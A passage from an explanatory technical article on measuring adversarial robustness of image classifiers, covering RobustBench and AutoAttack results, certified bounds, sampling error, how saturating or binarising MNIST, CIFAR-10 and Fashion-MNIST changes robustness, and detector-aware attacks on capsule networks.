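An equilibrium is a point where $f(z) = 0$, so features that start there stay there. It is stable if nearby features move towards it. Kang and colleagues train the network so that the features of each image start near a stable equilibrium, and fix the final layer so that the directions for different classes are as far apart as possible. The features of a perturbed image should then start slightly differently but return to the same equilibrium and give the same label. In one dimension with $f(z) = -z$, a disturbance shrinks to $e^{-5}$ of its original size, or less than 1%, in five units of time.

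The argument holds only near the equilibrium, and the budget bounds the change in pixels, not in features. A permitted change of 8/255 per pixel can become a large change in $z(0)$ after the many layers of the main network, and the features may then settle at the equilibrium of another class. The damping also shrinks the effect of small changes on the output, which is what the gradient measures, so the gradient can be too weak or distorted to guide the attack even when a larger step would succeed.

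The network had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, a result RobustBench marks as potentially unreliable. The network adds a new layer to a WideResNet-70-16 that somebody else had trained, so an attacker can run Auto-PGD on the WideResNet alone and try the resulting images on the full network. Combined with AutoAttack, this transfer attack reduced accuracy to 64.20%, compared with 66.56% for the WideResNet alone. More than 700 of the 10,000 images had counted as robust only because the attacks on the full network failed.

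### Where attack and proof nearly meet

Another entry has much lower robust accuracy, but its true value is known almost exactly. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020) trains networks so that their robustness is easier to prove. Its five-layer CIFAR-10 network has 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% certified accuracy, which is a proven lower bound on its accuracy under any future attack. AutoAttack failed on 3,264 test images and the certificate covers 3,224, so only 40 remain undecided.

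The trade-off is a clean accuracy of only 44.73%, about half that of the top network. RobustBench ranks the entry 92nd. The top network's robust accuracy of 73.71% has no comparable proof, so a better attack could lower it by an unknown amount. The long record of attacks on adversarially trained networks suggests that a drop to 32% is unlikely, but doesn't rule it out.

The bounds can also be close on MNIST. Croce and Hein tested a network trained for certification at a budget of 0.3. Its certified accuracy was 93.32%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. Its robust accuracy is about 60 points higher than that of the certified CIFAR-10 network, and a weak attack cannot explain this gap because nearly all of both figures is certified. The two networks were tested at different budgets, however, so the gap does not show how much harder CIFAR-10 is to defend than MNIST.

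### Sampling error and comparisons on the same images

Even a perfect attack would measure robustness only on the images in the test set. To estimate accuracy on new images of the same kind, a researcher needs a margin of error. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ randomly chosen images, the usual 95% margin is approximately

$$\pm 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Near 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error from sampling test images is 3.1 percentage points either way for 1,000 images, 1.4 for RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet images, 1 for 10,000 images, and 0.6 for SVHN's 26,032 test images. AutoAttack's random choices change the measured accuracy much less. When Croce and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network with four random seeds, its accuracy averaged 62.82% with a standard deviation of 0.016 points, or one or two images. Each run took almost 12 hours on one GPU.

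At 73.71% and 73.10%, two networks tested on separate sets of 10,000 images would have a difference of 0.61 points with a margin of 1.2, so it could easily be chance. But all entries face the same images. If the test set happens to contain many difficult pictures, both scores fall together and the difference hardly changes. Only images on which the two networks disagree affect it. If the first network alone is robust on $b$ images and the second alone on $c$, the difference and its margin are

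$$\frac{b-c}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Suppose the top network is robust on 181 images where its MeanSparse version fails, and the MeanSparse version is robust on 120 where the top network fails. They then disagree on 301 images and differ by 61, or 0.61 points, and the margin of error falls to about 0.34 points. If they disagreed on 1,001 images, the margin would be 0.62 points and the same difference could be due to chance. The leaderboard gives only totals, but researchers can count disagreements for the many networks whose weights RobustBench distributes.

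The margin of error accounts only for the choice of test images. It was about 0.8 points for MeanSparse's original robust accuracy of 75.28%, but a better attack lowered that accuracy by 2.2 points. Comparisons between datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, also lose the advantage of testing on the same images.

### Defences tuned to the test

Researchers may tune their defences to a fixed public test, deliberately or not. If a laboratory tries many modifications and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score, it may select a change that blocks the four attacks but leaves the network vulnerable to other adversarial examples. Researchers can also tune attacks to particular networks. Croce and colleagues note that researchers have tried new attacks so often on a few well-known networks, including the 2017 ones, that some attacks may work unusually well on those networks.

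The organisers reply that AutoAttack is only the starting point. Croce and Hein describe it as a minimal test for new defences. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, particularly on entries with a warning, and publish the results of successful ones in the column for best-known robust accuracy. They would also replace AutoAttack if another attack with fixed settings proved consistently stronger with a similar amount of computation. They don't require an adaptive attack for every entry because, according to the RobustBench FAQ, such attacks take a lot of time and cannot be standardised.

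RobustBench's best-known accuracies depend on volunteers, because an entry that nobody has attacked individually is listed with its AutoAttack accuracy. Only five of the 99 entries have a best-known accuracy more than 0.2 points below their AutoAttack result, and all five use something besides adversarial training of a conventional network, such as MeanSparse, a neural ODE or a mixture of several networks. For eleven conventional networks, the original papers added another strong attack to AutoAttack, and accuracy fell by no more than 0.13 points. An AutoAttack score is therefore probably close to the lowest accuracy that current attacks can reach on a conventional adversarially trained network. For a network with an unusual component, the score is weak evidence of robustness until someone has tested the network with an attack on that component.

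## Altered versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST

Adversarially trained networks keep much more accuracy on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, despite the larger MNIST budget. The datasets differ in subject, colour, image size and pixel values, so these figures alone cannot show which difference matters. To isolate the effect of pixel values, Ding and colleagues altered the images but kept them recognisable and their labels unchanged, then trained and attacked new networks on each altered version. The clean accuracy of ordinary networks changed little on most versions, but accuracy under attack ranged from 33% to 80% across the versions of CIFAR-10.

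### Smoothing and saturation

Smoothing makes MNIST less black-and-white. For each pixel, it averages the values in a small square around it, then keeps the original value or the average, whichever is brighter. Pen strokes stay white and gain a grey fringe, which widens as the side of the square (the kernel size) increases. Ding and colleagues also made MNIST more black-and-white by binarising it, rounding every pixel to 0 or 1.

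Saturation pushes the colour values of CIFAR-10 towards 0 and 1. For a saturation level $p$, each value $x$ becomes

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2} + \frac{1}{2}$$

Level 2 leaves the image unchanged. A pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at level 4, 0.91 at level 16, and 1 at an infinite level, which binarises the image. Levels below 2 pull values towards mid-grey, so 0.6 becomes 0.52 at level 1.

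Ding and colleagues trained an ordinary network on each version to measure how hard the task was, and a second network on PGD images to measure robustness. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and a 28-layer wide residual network for CIFAR-10. They tested the networks against PGD, with 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, and 10 steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The attacker acted after the smoothing or saturation, so the budget applied to the altered image. The altered versions are therefore new datasets, and the results do not show that saturating an image protects it from an attacker who changes the original.

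| Version | Ordinary training, clean | PGD training, clean | PGD training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binarised | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed, kernel 3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 91.3% |
| MNIST, smoothed, kernel 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed, kernel 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
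| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, level 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, binarised | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Full saturation raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from 43.2% to 79.7% and lowered its clean accuracy from 85.4% to 80.0%. Nearly all the remaining errors were on images that the network got wrong even without an attack. When the attacker tried to change the network's prediction, whether right or wrong, 99.2% of predictions stayed the same on the binarised images, compared with 43.6% on the originals.

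The effect on MNIST is smaller. The attack was also short by later standards. Longer attacks and Square Attack lowered the 2017 MNIST network's accuracy by several more points, so the MNIST figures are probably too high. However, the 12-point drop from the original images to kernel 8 is larger than those reductions.

### Why clean accuracy can hide the change

Saturation at any finite level is invertible, which means that the original value can be calculated from the new one. An invertible change cannot affect the lowest possible clean error. If $h^*$ is the best classifier for the original images and $T$ is the change, the classifier

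$$h'(z) = h^*\big(T^{-1}(z)\big)$$

undoes the change and then makes exactly the same predictions.

$T$ can change the lowest possible error under attack because it alters distances while the budget stays the same. For example, dividing every pixel value by ten loses no information, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can then cause at least as much error as one with a budget of 80/255 on the original images.

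Ding and colleagues give a more extreme example. Suppose an image consists of $d$ independent values, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its label depends only on whether the first value exceeds one half. A perfect classifier is vulnerable only if that value lies within $\varepsilon$ of one half, so its error under attack is $2\varepsilon$, or 6.3% at 8/255. An invertible map can rearrange the images so that the label depends instead on whether the sum of all the values exceeds $d/2$. The clean error of the best classifier is still zero, but its error under attack is now at least

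$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

With 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, this is 91.7%. The sum is typically about 16 from the halfway point, and an attacker who moves every value in the same direction can shift the sum by about 96. A classifier that always gave the same label would do better under attack, with an error of 50%.

The argument applies to the best possible classifier, and trained networks can do worse. Saturation at level 64 is still invertible, but the ordinary network's clean accuracy fell to 89.6%, presumably because the differences between shades had become too small for it to learn from.

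### Thresholding on MNIST

When every pixel in the original images is exactly 0 or 1, a very simple defence is to round each input value before classification. If an attack changes each pixel by less than 0.5, rounding restores the original image exactly, so accuracy under any such attack equals clean accuracy.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) analyzes how much training data robustness requires in two mathematical models of images. In the first, each pixel has one of two values and matches a pattern for the image's class slightly more often than not. One training image is enough to learn a classifier that, if each pixel is first rounded to the nearer value, has an error of at most 1% at any attack budget below half the distance between the two values. In the second, pixel values follow a bell curve around the class pattern. One image can still be enough for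 good accuracy on clean images, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels.

Real MNIST images come close to the binary case. Tramèr and colleagues found in 2017 that over 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. At a budget of 0.3, an attacker can therefore change the rounded value of at most about 47 of the 784 pixels. When the researchers rounded the inputs of a network that had no adversarial training, it misclassified at most 11.4% of images under an iterated white-box attack, which made it about as robust as the 2017 PGD-trained network.

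The 11.4% error was probably too low, because rounding masks gradients. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) computed gradients through a smooth approximation of rounding and ran a 100-step attack at the same budget. An ordinary MNIST network with rounding kept 75.4% accuracy (24.6% error), or 80.9% (19.1% error) after retraining on rounded images. The networks differed from the one tested in 2017, but rounding clearly helped, since the ordinary network had 0% accuracy without it.

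Chen and colleagues also certified some of this robustness. For each test image, they listed every rounded image that an attacker could produce and checked whether the network classified all of them correctly. This proved 96.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, but only 4.3% at 0.3. Most of that drop is due to computation, because 95.7% of the images had more than 33 million possibilities to check. Ding and colleagues had more success at 0.3 by removing the intermediate shades from the dataset. Their network, trained for certification on binarised MNIST, had 97.0% certified accuracy. The same method certified only 62.3% on the original images, although other certified training has since reached 93.32%.

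Even on MNIST, the benefit of rounding depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees, the rounding network and the 2017 PGD-trained network both still classified more than 95% of them correctly. Adding the l-infinity attack after the rotation reduced accuracy to 65% for both networks. When they also flipped five random pixels, both fell below 50%.

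### Thresholding on CIFAR-10

Rounding helps much less on the original CIFAR-10 images, because many pixels lie close to the threshold. Chen and colleagues tested it on an adversarially trained network at 8/255. With two levels per colour and retraining, accuracy under attack fell from 45.5% to 38.3%. More levels preserve more detail but lie closer together, so an attacker can more easily push a value from one level to the next. The best number of levels they tried gave an accuracy under attack of only 47.2%. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* also reports no significant benefit from a thresholding layer on CIFAR-10.

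Rounding works again on the saturated versions. The 8-bit values closest to mid-grey are 127 and 128. Saturation level 8 moves them to 0.125 from the midpoint, four times the budget, and level 16 moves them to 0.25, so no permitted perturbation can change the rounded image. An ordinary network trained on binarised CIFAR-10 has 80.3% clean accuracy, so putting a rounding step in front of it gives a robust accuracy of exactly 80.3% at level 8 and above. The rise from 43.2% to about 80% therefore reflects a real difference between the datasets rather than a weak attack on the saturated images.

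Adversarial training reached between 78.1% and 79.9% on these versions, so it did no better than the rounding step. The trained networks probably learned something similar to rounding. At level 16, ordinary networks had 92.9% clean accuracy, but adversarially trained ones had 79.9%, close to what is possible with binarised images. Original values of 0.6 and 0.9 are only 0.08 apart at this level, and the attacker can move each of them by 0.03. Such small differences can still help an ordinary network classify images but are of little use to a robust one.

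At level 4, the values 127 and 128 are 0.0313 from the midpoint, slightly less than the budget of 0.0314. The attacker can push only these two values across the midpoint, yet adversarial training achieved just 64.0%. The training may have missed some of the robustness these images allow, so a trained network's score does not directly measure how hard a dataset is to defend.

### Fashion-MNIST and its outlines

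Ding and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST to test whether a harder task is also harder to defend. They made a second version of the dataset with the Canny edge detector, which replaces each picture with its outlines. This removes shading and texture and leaves only two pixel values.

| Version | Ordinary training, clean | PGD training, clean | PGD training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
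| Fashion-MNIST, edges only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The edge version is harder for an ordinary network to classify but much easier to defend. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11.5 percentage points on the photographs and by only 1.1 on the outlines. Rounding explains the smaller drop, because it would give the ordinary network 88.3% accuracy under any attack with a budget below 0.5. As with saturation, the attacker altered the finished images, in this case the outlines. An attacker who could alter the photograph before edge detection might change which edges the detector found.

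Ding and colleagues do not state a separate budget for Fashion-MNIST, even in their appendix of training details, but they write that they ran the same experiments as on MNIST, which implies 0.3. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 and measured 71.5% accuracy under a 100-step attack on an adversarially trained network. That is six points above the 65.3%, a small difference for a threefold change in budget. Each group trained a network for its own budget, and the 40-step attack may also have missed many adversarial examples at 0.3.

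Rounding the Fashion-MNIST photographs to two grey levels gave mixed results. At a budget of 0.1, it raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 41.4%, or to 51.5% when Chen and colleagues chose the levels by clustering the pixel values. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 70.0% with simple rounding but rose to 74.3% with the clustered levels. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST, but rounding works less well on it because its images have more intermediate shades.

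### Gamma correction

Smoothing and heavy saturation are artificial, but cameras and photo software routinely change pixel values in a similar way. Gamma correction adjusts the exposure of an image by raising every value to a power:

$$\tilde{x} = x^{\gamma}$$

A power below 1 brightens the image and a power above 1 darkens it. Ding and colleagues made versions of CIFAR-10 with powers of 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4. Ordinary networks had almost the same clean accuracy on all versions, but adversarially trained networks varied widely in both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. The results appear only in a graph, without exact figures.

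Gamma correction can change measured robustness under a fixed budget because it redistributes contrast. Pixel values of 0.7 and 0.8 are 0.07 apart after a power of 0.6, so a budget of 8/255 covers almost half the gap. After a power of 1.4 they are 0.12 apart, and the same budget covers a quarter of it. The effect is reversed in dark areas, so the net result depends on whether a dataset's useful detail is in bright or dark areas. Two datasets of the same objects could therefore give different robustness figures because of the lighting or camera settings.

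### Less room for the attacker

Ding and colleagues tested whether saturation helps simply by leaving the attacker less room, because black and white values can move in only one direction. The volume of the permitted box around an image is

$$\mathrm{Vol}(x,\varepsilon) = \prod_{i=1}^{d}\big(\min(x_i+\varepsilon,\,1)-\max(x_i-\varepsilon,\,0)\big)$$

The box of allowed perturbations around an image of pure black and white values has volume $\varepsilon^d$, compared with $(2\varepsilon)^d$ if every value is at least $\varepsilon$ from the limits of the pixel range. When volumes are averaged on a log scale, the boxes around binarised CIFAR-10 images are smaller than those around the originals by a factor of about $2^{2988}$.

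If this lost volume caused the extra robustness, restoring it should remove that robustness. Ding and colleagues let the attack push pixel values below 0 or above 1, which gave every image a box of the same size. Accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 79.4% on binarised CIFAR-10, and from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original images. The largest change was on binarised MNIST, where accuracy fell from 98.1% to 96.1%. On some smoothed MNIST versions, accuracy rose slightly, so PGD must have missed some adversarial examples.

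The restored volume is of little use to an attacker because it lets a white pixel become brighter than white, which moves it further from the midpoint. Counting all possible perturbations doesn't show whether any of them makes the image resemble another class.

### More distance between classes

Saturation also moves images further apart, which might make the classes easier to separate. To estimate the distance between classes, Ding and colleagues first averaged each image's Euclidean distance to the nearest 10% of images from other classes. They then averaged the smallest 10% of these values within each class. They did not use l-infinity distance because it is close to 1 for almost any two images. A single pixel that is black in one image and white in the other is enough to make it 1.

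Across the altered datasets, a greater distance generally meant higher accuracy under attack. To test whether distance was the cause, Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the original and binarised MNIST images by moving every value towards mid-grey:

$$\tilde{x} = \alpha\,(x-0.5)+0.5$$

$\alpha$ was chosen so that the distance between classes matched that of a smoothed version of the data. Networks were then trained and attacked on the altered datasets with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.3.

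| Distance between classes | Smoothed MNIST | Original MNIST, less contrast | Binarised MNIST, less contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

Accuracy under attack differs by seven to nine points between datasets with the same distance, so distance alone cannot explain robustness, though it can still limit how much robustness is possible.

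Thresholding fits these results better. In the last row, the contrast factor for the binarised images is 0.79, which leaves pixel values of 0.105 and 0.895. Both are 0.395 from the midpoint, so rounding still undoes any perturbation of 0.3. Smoothing creates grey pixels that an attacker can push across the midpoint. But thresholding does not explain everything either. When Ding and colleagues trained networks on smaller samples, accuracy on binarised MNIST and binarised CIFAR-10 depended differently on the amount of training data, although both datasets contain only two pixel values.

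### Network size and training data

The CIFAR-10 pattern also held for a network one sixteenth as wide, where binarising the images raised accuracy under attack from 35.0% to 69.2%. On MNIST, grey fringes reduced accuracy more in small networks. The narrowest network had 94.5% accuracy on binarised digits but only 59.3% on digits smoothed with a kernel of 6, compared with 87.6% for the standard-width network on the same smoothed digits.

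Much of the difficulty on CIFAR-10 lies in generalising to new images. The standard-width network had enough capacity to keep 90.3% accuracy under attack on its original training images, but it kept only 43.2% on the test images. The gap was much smaller on the binarised version, with 99.9% on training images and 79.7% on test images. As Ding and colleagues added training images, test accuracy on MNIST levelled off at 27,000 images, while on CIFAR-10 it was still rising at the full training set. The later gains from synthetic CIFAR-10 images fit this pattern.

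*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that robustness grows only logarithmically with the amount of training data, and that careful image selection matters more than quantity. Some networks trained on small curated datasets were more robust than others trained on far larger ones. These results compare training datasets, so they do not show whether pixel values or some other property of the curated images made the difference.

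Image resolution can also affect robustness. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested image datasets built to isolate this factor and found that adversarial examples became easier to craft as resolution increased, across several architectures and defences. The study measured perturbations by mean squared error, so its results do not apply directly to a fixed l-infinity budget. They also do not establish whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the networks themselves.

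## MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN attacked side by side

Binarising CIFAR-10 changed only the pixel values, yet it raised accuracy under attack by more than 36 points. In comparisons between different datasets, the network, the perturbation budget and the attack usually change as well. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, ran the same four attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN classifiers. Their results are of limited use for comparing the datasets, because the MNIST budget was three times the other two and the attacks succeeded against nearly every network.

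### Three networks with a detector

Qin and colleagues mainly wanted to detect adversarial images, and their preferred design was a capsule network (CapsNet). A unit in an ordinary network outputs one number indicating whether a feature is present, while a capsule outputs a vector that also describes the feature's attributes. The last layer has one capsule per class, and an additional network reconstructs the image from the predicted class's capsule. If an attack makes the network classify a 4 as a 9, the reconstruction should differ noticeably from the input.

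The detector measures the Euclidean distance $d(x)$ between an image and its reconstruction and flags the image if $d(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Qin and colleagues set $\theta$ so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of unmodified validation images.

They compared the CapsNet with two convolutional networks of the same size. One, CNN+CR, divides its last hidden layer into one group of units per class and reconstructs the image from the predicted class's group. The other, CNN+R, reconstructs the image from the whole layer. All three had similar error rates on unmodified test images: 0.6 to 0.7% on MNIST, 9.3 to 9.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 9.3 to 10.7% on SVHN. None was adversarially trained.

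### How often the attacks succeeded

Three of the attacks stayed within a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN: FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. The iterative attacks took steps of 0.01, with 1,000 steps on MNIST, 500 on Fashion-MNIST and 200 on SVHN, enough to cross the allowed range at least ten times.

| Dataset and budget | Network | FGSM | PGD | PGD towards a random class |
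|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | CapsNet | 11% | 99% | 86% |
| | CNN+CR | 85% | 100% | 95% |
| | CNN+R | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | CapsNet | 35% | 87% | 55% |
| | CNN+CR | 74% | 100% | 89% |
| | CNN+R | 62% | 100% | 98% |
| SVHN, 0.1 | CapsNet | 74% | 99% | 84% |
| | CNN+CR | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| | CNN+R | 88% | 100% | 100% |

The first two columns of results give the share of all test images that the network misclassified under attack, including those it got wrong before the attack. Subtracting either figure from 100% gives accuracy under attack. The last column counts only images that the network assigned to the wrong class the attacker chose, so subtracting it from 100% does not give accuracy.

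Under untargeted PGD, accuracy was 0 or 1% in eight of the nine cases. Ordinary networks lose nearly all their accuracy on all three datasets at these budgets, so the study cannot be used to rank the datasets by robustness. The ninth case is the CapsNet's 13% on Fashion-MNIST, which is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Qin and colleagues do not report restarts or a margin loss for this attack, and either might lower the figure.

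The apparently larger differences in the FGSM column mostly reflect the weakness of the attack. On MNIST, FGSM fooled the CapsNet on 11% of images and PGD fooled it on 99%. The settings for FGSM are also unclear. Qin and colleagues list a step size of 0.05, a sixth of the MNIST budget, yet the attack's success rate on CNN+CR was 85%. Goodfellow and colleagues needed a budget of 0.25 for a similar result on an ordinary network, so Qin and colleagues' attack probably changed pixels by more than a single step of 0.05.

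The fourth attack, by Carlini and Wagner, looks for a perturbation with a small Euclidean length and has no l-infinity budget. It fooled all nine networks on 100% of images when any wrong label counted as a success. This result does not measure robust accuracy at l-infinity budgets of 0.3 or 0.1, because some of the perturbations may exceed those limits.

### Whether the detector noticed

An attack on a classifier with a detector has to change the label and also avoid being flagged. Qin and colleagues therefore report an undetected rate, the share of all images on which the attack did both:

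$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_i)\ne y_i \ \text{and}\ d(x'_i)\le\theta\big]$$

They first measured it for ordinary PGD, then for an attack that takes the detector into account. Each round of the second attack moves the image to raise the classification loss, then moves it to bring the image and its reconstruction closer together:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\delta + c\,\beta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta J)\big)$$

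$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\delta - c\,(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta d)\big)$$

Here $c$ sets the step size and $\beta$ balances the two aims. Qin and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for each network and dataset to make the attack as strong as possible.

| Dataset | Network | PGD, undetected | Detector-aware PGD, misclassified | Detector-aware PGD, undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
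| MNIST | CapsNet | 0% | 88.1% | 37.9% |
| | CNN+CR | 0% | 99.4% | 87.7% |
| | CNN+R | 0% | 95.1% | 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | CapsNet | 51% | 84.9% | 75.5% |
| | CNN+CR | 24% | 91.5% | 86.0% |
| | CNN+R | 34% | 98.9% | 90.0% |
| SVHN | CapsNet | 68% | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| | CNN+CR | 89% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| | CNN+R | 92% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

On MNIST, the detectors caught every successful PGD attack, but the adapted attack evaded them on 38 to 88% of images. On SVHN, the adapted attack evaded them almost every time. The CapsNet had the lowest undetected rate on all three datasets under the adapted attack, but the highest on Fashion-MNIST under ordinary PGD.

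On MNIST, 37.9% of attacked images fooled the CapsNet without being flagged. The other 62.1% were either classified correctly or flagged, with false alarms on about 5% of normal images. The CapsNet's robust accuracy in the usual sense is at most 1%, because it classified only 1% of images correctly under ordinary PGD. Papers on detectors and papers on classifiers therefore report different quantities, even when both call them robustness.

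Qin and colleagues attribute the weak detection on SVHN to Euclidean distance, which represents visual similarity poorly for colour images. The attack budgets may also matter, because larger perturbations are easier to detect. Perturbations could have a Euclidean length of up to 8.4 on MNIST but only 2.8 on Fashion-MNIST. However, detection was worse on SVHN than on Fashion-MNIST even though the SVHN limit was 5.5, about twice as large.

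### One scale for every budget

A budget has a meaning only together with a pixel range. If pixel values run from $a$ to $b$, the budget on the scale from 0 to 1 is

$$\varepsilon_{[0,1]} = \frac{\varepsilon}{b-a}$$

Many networks instead subtract the average from each colour channel and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma$. A budget applied after this step must be multiplied by $\sigma$ to convert it to the usual scale. With $\sigma = 0.2$, for example, a printed budget of 0.1 is 0.02 on that scale. If the three channels have different standard deviations, a single printed budget corresponds to three different limits.

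*On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) uses a budget of 0.1 on pixels scaled from −1 to 1, which is 0.05 on the usual 0 to 1 scale. *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy* (Chernyak, Raj and colleagues, 2021) attacks SVHN at 8/255. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (Addepalli, B.S. and colleagues, 2020) uses 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares kernel methods with networks trained on Fashion-MNIST at 6/255 and 12/255.

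| Work | Dataset | Budget as printed | On the scale from 0 to 1 | In 8-bit steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 | 76.5 |
| Qin and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST, SVHN | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |
| Qin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 8 |
| Liu and colleagues, training attack | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN | 0.1 | 0.05 | 12.75 |
| Chernyak and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 | 76.5 |
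| Chernyak and colleagues | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 8 |
| Addepalli and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 | 76.5 |
| Addepalli and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |
| Addepalli and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 8 |
| *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* | Fashion-MNIST | 6/255, 12/255 | 0.024, 0.047 | 6, 12 |

"Robust on SVHN" can refer to a limit of 25.5 steps in one paper and 8 in another, a more than threefold difference. The limit also varies within the capsule study by Qin and colleagues, which allowed an attacker 25.5 steps on SVHN and 8 on CIFAR-10, even though the images in both datasets have the same size and format.

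### Certified distances and network size

For each test image, Liu and colleagues calculated a budget within which the network provably keeps its label. They averaged these certified distances over the test set instead of measuring accuracy at a fixed budget. Their method bounds each output of the network over the whole box. An image is certified if the lowest possible logit for the correct class is above the highest possible logit for every other class.

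The bounds are loose because the method replaces part of the network with something simpler. A standard unit passes on its input $z$ if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If the input may lie anywhere between a negative value $l$ and a positive value $u$, Liu and colleagues enclose the output between two parallel lines:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,z - \frac{ul}{u-l}$$

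With $l=-1$ and $u=1$, an input of 0 gives an output of 0, but the lines allow any output from 0 to 0.5. Later layers combine the slack from all such units. Liu and colleagues note that bounds generally become looser as layers grow wider.

| Dataset | Units in each of three hidden layers | Ordinary training | In 8-bit steps | PGD training | In 8-bit steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 0.0295 | 3.8 | 0.0692 | 8.8 |
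| MNIST | 300 | 0.0309 | 3.9 | 0.0507 | 6.5 |
| MNIST | 500 | 0.0319 | 4.1 | 0.0436 | 5.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,024 | 0.0134 | 1.7 | 0.0208 | 2.7 |
| SVHN | 1,024 | 0.0022 | 0.28 | 0.0054 | 0.69 |

The four-decimal figures are in the paper's units, from −1 to 1. Even after PGD training, the average certified distance for SVHN is less than one 8-bit step, the smallest change an image file can store. A certified distance is a lower bound, so a successful attack may need a larger budget.

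The certified distance on Fashion-MNIST is less than half that on MNIST, but the Fashion-MNIST network is also at least twice as wide. On MNIST, widening the PGD-trained network from 100 to 500 units reduced the certified distance by 37%, although clean accuracy rose from 98.1% to 98.8%. With ordinary training, the same widening increased the certified distance by 8%. Because the effect of width depends on the training method, a simple factor can't correct for it, and it is unclear from these figures how much of the difference between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST comes from the images.

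Fashion-MNIST and SVHN are easier to compare because their networks have equally wide hidden layers. The certified distance on Fashion-MNIST is six times as large as on SVHN with ordinary training and almost four times as large with PGD training. But SVHN images have nearly four times as many input values, so each unit in the first layer sums more perturbed terms.

This difference almost disappears when the budget can vary by pixel. Liu and colleagues also searched for the largest-volume box they could certify, with a separate limit for each pixel, and averaged the limits on a log scale. For the PGD-trained networks, the average was 0.0306 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.0281 on SVHN, or 3.9 and 3.6 steps. The most sensitive pixels determine a uniform limit, and the SVHN network tolerated much larger changes to the others.

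### A 100-step attack that changed nothing

Chernyak and colleagues trained networks without any attacks. They added ten randomly perturbed copies of every image to the training set and kept those copies fixed. On MNIST, five such networks averaged 99.49% accuracy both on clean images and under a white-box PGD attack with a budget of 0.3.

The attack took 100 steps of 1/255, so each pixel could move by at most 100/255, or 0.39. That is enough to reach either edge of the box from the original value, which takes 77 steps, but not to cross from one edge to the other, which takes 153. This limit matters little on MNIST, because a black or white pixel can cross its entire permitted range in 77 steps.

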